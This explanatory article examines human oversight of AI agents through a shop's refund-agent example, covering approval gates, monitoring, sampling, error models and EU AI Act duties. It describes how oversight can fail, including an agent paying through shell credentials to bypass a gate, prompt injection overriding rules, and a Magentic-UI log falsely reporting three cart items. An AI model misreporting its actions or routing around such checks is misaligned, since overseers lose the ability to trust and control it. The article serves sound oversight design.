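# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: does it make workflows more robust?

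## What does it mean to combine human oversight with an autonomous agent?

Human oversight of an AI agent means that people approve, watch or review the work that an AI system carries out through other software. Companies now give these systems multi-step jobs, such as changing code, filing expense claims or answering customer complaints, and many keep a person in the process to catch the system's mistakes. It is still unclear whether a person and an agent together are more robust than either alone.

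### A refund agent

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. A tool call is one action that the agent requests from outside software. The workflow is the sequence from a person's request to the finished result, including every check along the way.

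An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, issues a $40 refund and writes back to confirm. The last three steps are tool calls, to the order database, the payment service and the mail system. The lookup only fetches information, while the payment and the message change something in the world. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes the same distinction between data tools and action tools, and recommends rating each tool's risk by whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money it can move.

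The example is close to what developers build and test. OpenAI's guide lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, because exceptions and context matter too much for fixed rules. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, includes a retail shop with tools for finding a user, reading an order and transferring the customer to a human. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces a policy for such a retail agent, which must authenticate the customer, list the details of any database change, and get the customer's explicit approval before making it. This approval protects the customer against an unwanted cancellation, but it does little to protect the shop against too large a refund.

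### Why acting differs from advising

OpenAI's *Building agents* does not count a system that only answers questions as an agent. If the shop's model only advised a clerk, a mistaken "refund $400" would have no effect until the clerk acted on it. When the agent makes the same mistake, the shop loses $400 unless something stops the refund.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this is why reliability standards should rise with autonomy. A person who approves the output before it takes effect can catch errors, but in an unattended workflow the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Their tests are directly relevant to the refund case, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation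 across all the models they ran on τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks.

The shop also hands over some judgement. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes delegating an action from delegating discretion, meaning the choice of how to do the task. A refund agent turns a goal ("settle this complaint") into a plan, and the plan into tool calls, and it can go wrong at either step. The result can also be correct when the procedure is faulty. If the agent opens the wrong order, and that order happens to include a $40 kettle too, it pays the correct refund, but the same mistake will lead to a wrong refund when the orders don't match.

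### Before, during and after

A person can check the agent at different times. At an approval gate, the agent must stop until someone allows or refuses its next action or plan. OpenAI's developer tools support this by pausing the run at a sensitive tool call, such as cancelling a customer's order, until a person decides. Live monitoring means watching the agent while it works and being able to interrupt it. After-the-fact review means checking the output or the action record once the work is done.

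In the refund example, the timing of a check determines whether it can prevent the payment. A clerk at an approval gate can stop the $400 before it leaves the account. A clerk who watches live can stop it only by noticing the error between lookup and payment, which may be seconds apart. A clerk who reviews the day's refunds each evening has to ask for the money back. Policy documents often describe a human who approves or completes part of the work as "in the loop", and one who watches from a distance and interrupts when necessary as "on the loop".

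A person may check an agent's result, the actions that led to it, or both, and may check one carefully but not the other. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These are self-reports, and the sample was not meant to represent all developers. The same distinction applies to refunds, where a clerk can read every outgoing email without learning which customer records the agent opened.

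### Five roles for the user

Developers choose how much an agent does without its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

| Role of the user | What the user does | In the refund workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The clerk handles the complaint and has the agent find the order or draft a reply |
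| Collaborator | Shares planning and execution with the agent; can take over at any time | The clerk judges the damage while the agent prepares the payment |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and direction, usually by message; may have no way to take over | The agent runs the case and asks how the shop treats cracked goods |
| Approver | Responds only when the agent meets a blocker or needs a sign-off | The agent asks for a yes or no on payments above $100 |
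| Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays every refund it judges valid |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles to sort companies' agents by risk. It traces the roles to a much older scale, Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability. The shop can require a very capable model to ask before each payment and let a weak model run unattended on a small, well-defined job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on the tools the agent can use. A bot that can only look up orders could run all night unsupervised without moving any money. The shop can therefore reduce its risk by removing a tool as well as by adding human supervision.

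The roles describe formal powers, and real workflows mix them. One refund agent might treat the clerk as an observer for $10 payments and as an approver for $500 payments. When Wu and colleagues piloted their survey with the five roles as answer options, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, and the team replaced them with a simpler scale. A more serious gap is that an approver can approve everything. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an open problem.

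Their proposed test of autonomy assumes that user involvement raises an agent's success rate. Evaluators would run the agent with no user involvement, then add more and more until the agent passes a threshold of success. Yet the same essay grants that a user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow. So the level of involvement cannot serve as a measure of robustness, and evaluators have to measure the outcomes.

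### Measuring robustness

Robustness is how well a workflow keeps harmful errors rare, and recovers from them, when agents make mistakes, load rises or conditions change. Several metrics can measure it.

Residual error is the share of results still wrong after review. If an agent gets 50 of 1,000 refunds wrong and a reviewer catches and corrects 30 of them, her detection rate is 60%. If she also refuses 5 correct refunds (false alarms), then those 5 and the 20 errors she missed leave 25 of the 1,000 customers with the wrong result, a residual error of 2.5%.

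Counting errors treats a $2 overpayment like a $20,000 one, so severity needs a measure too. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the classical product:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Expected harm is the probability that the agent breaks a rule times the average harm when it does. A known weakness of this product is that it can be the same for frequent small losses and rare large ones. An agent that overpays by $10 in one case out of 100 and an agent that overpays by $10,000 in one case out of 100,000 both cost ten cents per request on average, but a small shop might survive only the $10 mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues use the same product but leave it out of their overall reliability score, because good averages there could hide a rare disaster. Pan and colleagues also measure the fraction of violations that some control blocks before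 they have an external effect, a measure that suits approval gates especially well.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it runs the same task. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, as do five failures, while four successes give 0.36. Consistency helps an overseer even when the agent fails, because the failures are predictable. If the agent always mishandles orders that shipped in two parcels, the shop can send those orders to a clerk, but if it mishandles one order in five at random, the clerk has to check every order to catch the errors.

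Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They found low outcome consistency in all of them, and overall reliability improved only slightly over the period while accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. Its newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later releases may do better.

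Errors that get through differ in how long they last. Pan and colleagues measure recoverability by the mean time to detect a failure, the mean time to recover from it, and the success of rollback (restoring the earlier state). A mistaken $400 payment costs the shop almost nothing if the clerk spots it within ten minutes, while the payment service can still cancel it. If it goes unnoticed until the quarterly accounts, the shop needs the customer's goodwill to recover the money.

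These figures apply to the conditions in which they were measured, and judging robustness requires knowing how they change when conditions do. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under disturbance by its accuracy in normal conditions. Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, but many lost some when the same instruction was reworded. The same ratio can be calculated for a human reviewer. If her detection rate is 60% at 50 refunds a day and 30% at 500, her ratio is 0.5. Comparing the agent and reviewer together with each of them alone requires measuring all three on the same cases.

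### Error, overload and drift

The workflow faces three kinds of strain. The simplest is error, as when the agent misreads the complaint, opens the wrong order or types an extra zero. The human check catches these mistakes, as the shop intended.

Overload occurs when work arrives for review faster than people can review it well. A clerk who needs three minutes to review a refund can check 160 in an eight-hour day. If a holiday sale brings 600, the shop must let some refunds through unread, keep customers waiting, or have the clerk decide each case in 48 seconds. This can happen even if the agent is no worse than it was the week before. Passi and Singh note that an agent loses much of its practical value if its every action needs review, so the reason for using an agent also creates pressure to review less.

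Drift is gradual change in the agent, its tasks, its permissions or its reviewers that makes an earlier check less effective. For example, the vendor updates the model, the shop raises the unreviewed limit from $50 to $200, or the clerk who knew the product range leaves. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician accepts it, although no component appears to have failed on its own. They conclude that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the tools or the workflow changes, and that someone must then retest the affected parts.

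The strains also make one another worse. For example, if a model update doubles the number of doubtful refunds, the clerk receives twice as many cases but has no more time to review them.

### What the person needs

Giving a person the power to approve an agent's actions does not ensure that they can use it well. Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention.

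Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls do. The refund clerk should know, for example, that the agent cannot see the customer's photograph of the kettle, or that it often miscalculates partial refunds. Without this knowledge, she cannot tell a routine case from one that needs three minutes of her time.

Observation means seeing enough of the work to judge it, including intermediate steps and the information the agent relied on. If an agent is about to refund the wrong order, a reviewer can't tell from a prompt that reads "Refund $40 to this customer?", but could if the prompt also showed the order next to the complaint. More data is not always better, since the mistake would be hard to find in a raw log of every tool call.

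Control is the power to direct and limit the agent by setting which tools and data it may use, which actions need confirmation, and which are forbidden. The shop might cap payments at the price of the order and forbid refunds to any card other than the one used for the order, and these limits would apply even when the clerk is away.

Intervention means pausing the agent, redirecting it, undoing its work or shutting it down while that can still help. The clerk must act on a refund while the payment can still be cancelled, and on the email before it is sent. The clerk also needs the authority to intervene. If only a manager can stop the agent and the manager is away, a clerk who notices a wrong refund can't prevent it.

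Passi and Singh report that builders of the systems they observed put most of their effort into intervention, even though it depends on the other conditions. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The person answering the prompt may then take the blame for failures she had no real chance to prevent. Passi and Singh call this position a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from Madeleine Clare Elish.

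Their framework rests on earlier scholarship, interviews and fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, and they do not measure how much each condition lowers residual error. It is most useful as a list of ways a formal check can fail in practice. They also claim that an agent that is right most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and stop noticing the exceptions. If the refund agent errs once in 1,000 payments, the clerk may go weeks without seeing a reason to look closely.

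## Where in a workflow can people check an agent, and how does each check work?

People can check an agent by approving its plan or individual actions, monitoring it live, or reviewing its work afterwards. Each check gives them different information and so misses different errors. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, combines all of these checks (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Its agent browses the web, runs code and handles files, and its interface lets the user edit the plan, watch the browser, approve risky actions and review the finished work.

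### Approving the plan

When a user gives Magentic-UI a task, the agent first asks a question if the request seems unclear. It then lists the steps it plans to take in plain English. The user can rewrite steps, send comments, ask for a new plan or press "Accept", and the agent doesn't start until they accept. If it later finds that the plan isn't working, it must get approval for a new one.

Mozannar and colleagues expect this to save effort, because a plan is easy to correct before the work starts. In their example, a user asks for a Surface laptop charger and sees that the agent plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step in seconds. The team chose plain-language steps because people can read them easily, although computer programs would have allowed more complicated plans.

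An agent's plan for a refund might read "find the order, assess the damage, refund the price, write to the customer". A clerk reviewing the plan can notice that it doesn't include asking for a photograph, but she can't catch the agent opening the wrong order or mistakenly typing $400, because those steps come later. Plan approval also comes too early to catch problems that arise during the work, such as an email containing instructions planted to manipulate the agent (prompt injection).

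### Approving each action

At an approval gate for a single action, the agent pauses and shows a person the tool it is about to call and the inputs, for example "refund, order 4417, $400". LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, says the person can approve the call, reject it, or edit it before it runs. Developers can put the pause inside a tool, so that every use triggers it, or attach a condition such as "only above $100".

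Magentic-UI's approval gate depends on the type of action, which developers label in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user must approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while those that never are, such as scrolling, go ahead without approval. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user.

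If a developer gives an action the wrong label, the person never sees it. Ten refunds of $40 to the same customer may also look fine when each appears on its own screen. A gate also covers only the route where it is placed. If the refund agent can run shell commands, and the shell holds the password for the payment service, the agent can pay without calling the refund tool. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) acknowledge in *Agent-Native Applications* that their layer of control software, which sits between agents and their tools, can control only the interactions that pass through it.

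A separate layer is still safer than an instruction in the agent's prompt to "ask before paying", which works only if the agent follows it. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 150 times with a script that approved every request. Those runs test whether the software pauses at the right places, but not how well a person would answer.

### Watching and interrupting

Magentic-UI lets users monitor an agent as it works by showing a running account of its steps beside its browser, with an animation that previews the next action. Users can pause the agent, take over the browser, fix something and hand control back.

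Watching an agent work is more demanding the longer it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (from when the agent starts working until it stops) lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns exceeded 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

Many interruptions have little to do with stopping harm. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone.

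A person watching live can't stop actions that happen too fast, and will also miss anything that happens off screen. Magentic-UI lets a user run several tasks at once and marks the ones that need an answer, but someone watching one browser can't see what the other agents are doing. Mozannar and colleagues consider people's ability to oversee all the agents the main limit on running them in parallel.

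Interrupting an agent can also leave work half done. If the clerk stops the refund agent after it pays the customer but before it emails her, she has her money but no explanation. A colleague who finds the complaint still open may pay her again.

### Reviewing finished work

When Magentic-UI finishes a task, the reviewer gets an answer, any files, a record of the agent's actions with links to screenshots, and a box for follow-up questions. The reviewer has more time than at an approval gate and can compare all of the work with the original request.

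But the agent's log can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI. One participant was ordering a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

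Omissions are even harder to spot, because a list of actions does not include the pages an agent never opened. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also asked an agent to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. In most of the wrong attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, even though its heading was visible on the screen.

A clerk who reviews refunds should compare them with the payment service's statement and the original complaints. If she relies on the agent's summary, she may accept the agent's mistake.

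### Checking a random sample

If a shop can't review every refund, the clerk can check a random sample in full, such as 50 of the day's 1,000. The sample must be random because one picked by the agent or the clerk may leave out a whole class of mistakes.

Suppose that a share p of refunds is wrong and that the clerk recognises every error she sees. The chance that a sample of n refunds contains at least one error is about

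1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A clerk who checks a modest sample of refunds will soon find a common fault but can miss a rare one for weeks. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including an error. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to 5%, and the clerk would need to read about 3,000 refunds to raise it to 95%.

Sampling corrects few errors directly. A clerk who reads 5% of refunds will find, on average, at most 5% of the mistakes. Sampling is more useful for measuring how often the agent makes mistakes. If the clerk finds four wrong refunds on Tuesday after a month with almost none, she has good reason to stop the agent and look for the cause. Because a small sample can miss a rare and expensive error, the clerk might read every refund above $200 and sample the rest.

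### What a pause requires

A person may take minutes or days to answer an approval request, so the software has to keep the agent's work until then. LangGraph saves the agent's state (its data and its place in the workflow) under an identifier. When the answer arrives, the program uses that identifier to load the state and continue. LangChain advises developers to save the state in durable storage, such as a database, because a restart could otherwise erase both the work and the request.

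LangGraph then waits indefinitely, so the developer needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a published template for n8n, a platform for building automated workflows from ready-made blocks. The template sends AI-written content to a reviewer through Slack or email. Approved content is published, rejected content goes down a separate path, and a request that times out goes to a manager. A developer could instead treat silence as a rejection, but treating it as approval would let unreviewed content through after a delay.

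Pausing can also make an action run twice. When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. Suppose one step enters the refund in the shop's accounts, asks the clerk to approve it, and then pays it. After she approves, the step enters the refund a second time. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause, preferably in a separate step, or to make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. For example, the payment service could accept each refund number only once.

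The same protection is also useful when there is no pause. If a payment goes through but the connection fails before the agent gets the confirmation, an automatic retry may pay the customer again. Tang and colleagues found 1,854 automatic-retry settings in the 6,003 workflows they studied.

The situation may also change while the agent waits. For example, it might ask about a $400 refund on Friday and get the clerk's approval on Monday, after a colleague has paid the customer by phone on Saturday. LangChain recommends that the program read prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before it changes anything. The refund agent should look up the order again and cancel the payment if the customer already has her money. If the amount has changed to $450, the agent needs a new approval, because the clerk agreed only to $400.

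Ordinary programming mistakes can break a gate. LangGraph triggers a pause by raising an exception, which programs normally use to report an error. If the surrounding code catches every exception, the question never reaches the clerk. LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within a step. If the code skips a question when the step restarts, the clerk's "yes" could go to the wrong payment. Developers can look for such faults by sending test refunds through the gate and refusing them.

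### Limiting what a missed error costs

Every check misses some errors, so a robust workflow also limits the damage each error can do, most directly by restricting the agent's permissions. In a sample configuration from Luo and Leon-Garcia, a research agent can search files and fetch web pages, and a writing agent can read files and save notes. The whole job must stop after 180 seconds, 40 calls to a language model or one dollar of spending.

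Limits on totals matter because small errors add up. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay $40 each to customers who aren't owed anything. A per-payment cap above $40 won't stop these payments, but a daily cap of $2,000 will stop them after 50.

A sandbox is a computing environment that isolates an agent from the rest of a machine or network. Magentic-UI runs its browser and code in separate containers, so the agent's browser has no access to the user's logged-in accounts, and the agent can reach only a shared folder on the user's machine. Users can also list the websites the agent may visit, and it must ask before going anywhere else. Sandboxes do little about actions that are meant to have outside effects, though. A refund agent has to move real money, so a sandbox won't stop it from issuing a wrong refund.

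An agent can make its changes in a staging copy, which is a duplicate of the live system, and a person checks them before publishing. This suits price lists, web pages and code. Email drafts work the same way. One n8n template that Tang and colleagues describe looks for new Gmail messages every 15 minutes, sorts them and saves replies as drafts, which are sent only when a person sends them.

Backups can restore data that an agent has deleted or overwritten, but not changes made since the last copy. The agent must not have access to the backup, or a single error could destroy both versions. Backups also can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

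Sometimes a shop can create an undo step by adding a delay. If it holds each refund for an hour before sending it to the payment service, anyone who spots a mistake in that hour can cancel the refund at no cost. The delay helps only if someone looks in time, so the clerk should draw her daily sample from refunds still on hold.

### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

The shop can choose a check for each action based on how much a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it. In the table, we assume the shop waits an hour before paying each refund.

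| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can the shop undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Small | Nothing to undo, unless private data leaks | Run it and keep a log |
| Save a draft reply | None until someone sends it | Yes | Run it |
| Send a reply | Usually small | No | Run it for standard wording; a clerk reads anything else |
| Refund $40 | Small | Yes, for an hour | Run it, sample the results and cap the daily total |
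| Refund $400 | Substantial | Yes, for an hour | A clerk approves it first |
| Change the refund rules | Large, since it affects every later case | Yes for the rules, but not for refunds already paid | A manager publishes it from a staging copy |
| Refund to a different card | Large, because of fraud | Rarely | Remove the option from the agent; a clerk handles the case |

How much harm an action can do often doesn't match how hard it is to undo. Nobody can unsend an email, but a clumsy apology does the shop little harm. A manager can restore the old refund rules in a minute, but by then the agent may have paid hundreds of people under the wrong ones. Magentic-UI's fixed labels cover only reversibility, so its user has to approve even harmless file uploads.

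The refunds in the two rows use the same tool, so the shop can't choose checks by tool alone. It also has to look at the inputs, such as the amount and the card, and at what the agent has done earlier in the day. A $40 request that would be the customer's tenth this month should get the same check as the $400 refunds.

### Interruptions against protection

More approval requests give people more chances to stop an error, but take more time and attention. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examine this trade-off in 21 agent products. As of April 2026, 16 of them let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network access, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write standing rules.

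Wang and colleagues rate approval during the work as the most protective of these methods and the most tiring. They report that one request to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can produce dozens of approval prompts. The high rating for protection depends on people reading the prompts, which needs to be tested empirically.

Boundaries need less attention, but they tend to widen. Each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent gains a permission that it may keep long after the task is over. Only two of the products offered a way to narrow permissions again. Users can easily write rules in plain language, but then the agent has to interpret and follow them itself, and a successful prompt injection could make it ignore them. Rules in a formal language avoid this because ordinary software enforces them, but most users can't write them.

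The survey relies on public documentation, and the researchers rated burden and protection by their own judgement, without testing on users. It also counts how many products offer a feature, which may differ greatly from how many people turn it on and how often. The refund shop still illustrates the trade-off between burden and protection. At three minutes each, reviewing all 600 holiday refunds would take 30 hours. If only 60 of them exceed $100, a gate at that level would take three hours, but a mistake of up to $100 could get through in any of the other 540.

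Wang and colleagues suggest moving some questions to the start of the task, when the user is already thinking about it. For the shop, this could mean deciding once, in the morning, how to treat cracked goods, so the agent doesn't ask about every kettle.

### How common are these checks?

In a 2026 study, Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

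The 73% is an upper limit. Claude classified the tool calls, and Anthropic's staff checked by hand and found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. But a customer may review the work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. The sample comes from one provider, and nearly half of it is software engineering. It counts individual tool calls, so a coding job with hundreds of steps has far more weight than a short office task. Some of the actions were probably tests with no real effects.

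People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where Anthropic notes that approving every step is less practical. In a sample of this size, 0.8% would still amount to about 8,000 irreversible actions.

Tang and colleagues studied 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. They traced each model's output up to six steps forward to see whether it could reach an outside service and what steps came in between. Only 167 workflows (2.78%) had a human approval step before an outside action. In 26.52%, the output could reach an outside service without passing through any approval, logic or validation step. Another 41.80% had automatic checks or branching before the outside service, but no detected approval step.

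These percentages may not describe real businesses, because templates are examples for others to copy and many firms keep their working versions private. A company that adopts a template can add its own approval step. The count could also miss people who work outside the workflow, such as someone who reads a saved draft in Gmail and then sends it.

The two figures for human involvement measure different things. Anthropic counted any sign that a person was taking part, such as a programmer chatting with a coding agent. Tang and colleagues looked for a specific approval step in workflows that often start on a schedule or when a message arrives, with no one present. Neither study measured how often a person examined an action before it took effect.

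### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They also need the power to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Halting an agent safely means deciding in advance what happens to half-finished work, such as a refund that has gone out without its email.

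The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. One exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some policing and border uses are exempt. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells agents, opposes any general rule that people approve every action. It argues that such a rule would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

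These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

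The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens the shop's job applicants would belong to this group, but one that handles refunds for cracked kettles probably would not.

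## When should adding a reviewer reduce errors?

A reviewer reduces errors if she fixes more of the agent's mistakes than she introduces by interfering with correct work. That depends on how often the agent errs, how many of its errors she notices, and what happens after a false alarm.

### The residual-error model

Suppose a clerk reviews every refund that the agent prepares. Five probabilities describe what happens:

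- p: the agent gets a refund wrong
- d: the clerk notices a wrong refund (her detection rate)
- r: she repairs a wrong refund once she has noticed it
- f: she raises a false alarm over a correct refund
- h: a false alarm turns a correct refund into a wrong one

A refund can end up wrong in two ways. The agent may make a mistake that survives review, which has probability p(1 − dr), since the clerk removes a mistake only if she both notices and repairs it. Or the agent gets the refund right and the clerk spoils it, which has probability (1 − p)fh. The residual error is the sum:

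E = p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)fh

Without review, the error rate is simply p. Review therefore helps when E is smaller than p, which simplifies to

pdr > (1 − p)fh

The left side is the share of refunds that the clerk puts right, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

The table shows the result for 1,000 refunds, with r = 0.9, f = 0.05 and h = 0.2. These values are illustrative.

| Agent's error rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Agent's errors that remain | Errors the clerk adds | Wrong after review |
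|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 23 | 9.5 | 32.5 (3.25%) |
| 5% | 13.6% | 43.9 | 9.5 | 53.4 (5.3%) |
| 0.5% | 60% | 2.3 | 10 | 12.3 (1.2%) |

In the first row, review cuts wrong refunds from 50 to about 33. In the second, the clerk notices only 13.6% of errors, the rate found in an experiment on approving agents' actions, and the shop would do slightly better without her. In the third, she is as alert as in the first row, but the agent makes only five mistakes, so she has few to fix and still questions about 50 correct refunds.

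Review breaks even when the agent's error rate is p = fh / (fh + dr). This rate is 1.8% for the clerk who notices 60% of errors and 7.6% for the one who notices 13.6%. Even a clerk who noticed and repaired every mistake would do net harm if the agent erred less than about 1% of the time.

The more accurate the agent, the less harm the shop can tolerate from false alarms. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability research, estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop being an issue. At 99.9% accuracy, the clerk with a 60% detection rate would help only if fewer than about one in 90 of her false alarms led to a wrong refund.

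The value of h depends on the type of check. A clerk who can edit refunds might change a correct $40 to $14. At a pure approval gate, she can only approve or reject a refund, and if someone looks at rejected cases again, a false alarm may only cause a delay. Then h is zero, and review can't raise the error rate no matter how careless the clerk is. If nobody looks again, the customer never gets the refund they are owed, and h is close to one.

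The formula also gives every error the same weight. If the agent's errors cost L each on average and the clerk's cost M, review lowers the expected loss when pdrL > (1 − p)fhM. In the table's last row, the clerk adds 3.7 errors for each one she removes. Leaving aside her wages, she is still worth having if the agent's errors cost more than 3.7 times as much as hers.

### Detection rates need false-alarm rates

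A clerk can always catch more errors by questioning more refunds. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a reviewer who rejected everything would detect every error. The paper models a reviewer who sees noisy evidence and objects when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the share of errors the reviewer catches and the share of correct decisions the reviewer objects to.

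In that model, a clerk who catches 60% of errors with 5% false alarms could catch 85% by accepting 20% false alarms. If the agent errs 5% of the time, she would then repair about 38 refunds in 1,000 and spoil about 38 others. At the lower rates, she would repair about 17 more refunds than she spoiled, so the extra vigilance would leave the shop worse off.

Measured values vary with the task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. With r and h as before, a reviewer with these overall rates would break even at an agent error rate of about 4.8%.

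An AI reviewer in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into scientific papers. In a separate test, people confirmed 83% of the mistakes it flagged. The share of alarms that are real depends partly on how common errors are, so f wasn't necessarily 17%. For the clerk with d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, 39% of alarms are real when the agent errs 5% of the time, and 6% when it errs 0.5% of the time.

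Repair matters as much as detection, because d and r enter the formula only as a product. Better detection would therefore do little if people can't correct the errors found. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags errors in US food-assistance payments for people to correct, with baseline detection and correction rates of 80%. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if either rate fell to 60%, and 21 did if either rose to 100%.

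### Errors across many steps

An agent's job usually has several steps, and one bad step can spoil all of it. If a job has n necessary steps, and each goes wrong with probability e independently of the others, the job succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step of a 20-step job has a 1% error rate, about 82% of jobs succeed. If review removes 60% of the errors at each step and adds none, the error rate per step falls to 0.4%, and about 92% of jobs succeed.

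The result changes a lot if the reviewer does add errors, because a reviewer who checks 20 steps can introduce an error at each one. With the illustrative values from the table and a detection rate of 60%, reviewing each step would raise its error rate from 1% to 1.45%. Only 75% of the jobs would then succeed, fewer than with no review.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, which isn't always true of real agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline. Under this assumption, an agent with a 1% error rate per step is more likely to fail than succeed once a job reaches 69 steps. The actual success rate would be higher if the agent recovered from mistakes and lower if its mistakes caused others. The paper cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. When agents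 behave this way, an outside check is most valuable soon after the first mistake.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at the software company Postman compared the formula's predictions with actual results. They gave 19 models jobs of up to 20 linked subtasks, and also gave them each subtask separately. Multiplying the separate success rates predicted that 41% of the 20-subtask jobs would succeed, but 74% did. These figures exclude two groups of jobs, which included many that no model completed.

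Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a long job had to pass only the final checks and the earlier ones that later work depended on. The researchers attribute the rest to correlation, because a model that handles the early parts of a job tends to handle the later ones too. The study shows that simple multiplication can give far too pessimistic an estimate, but not how far off the estimate is in ordinary work.

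In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the agent made all the required changes correctly but then gave a faulty final answer, such as one with a wrong value or a missing field. A person approving each action would have had no reason to refuse those changes, but someone checking the final answer could have caught the mistake. Almost all of these cases came from two of the nine simulated environments, so agents may well fail at other points in other kinds of work.

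### Why average accuracy is a poor value for p

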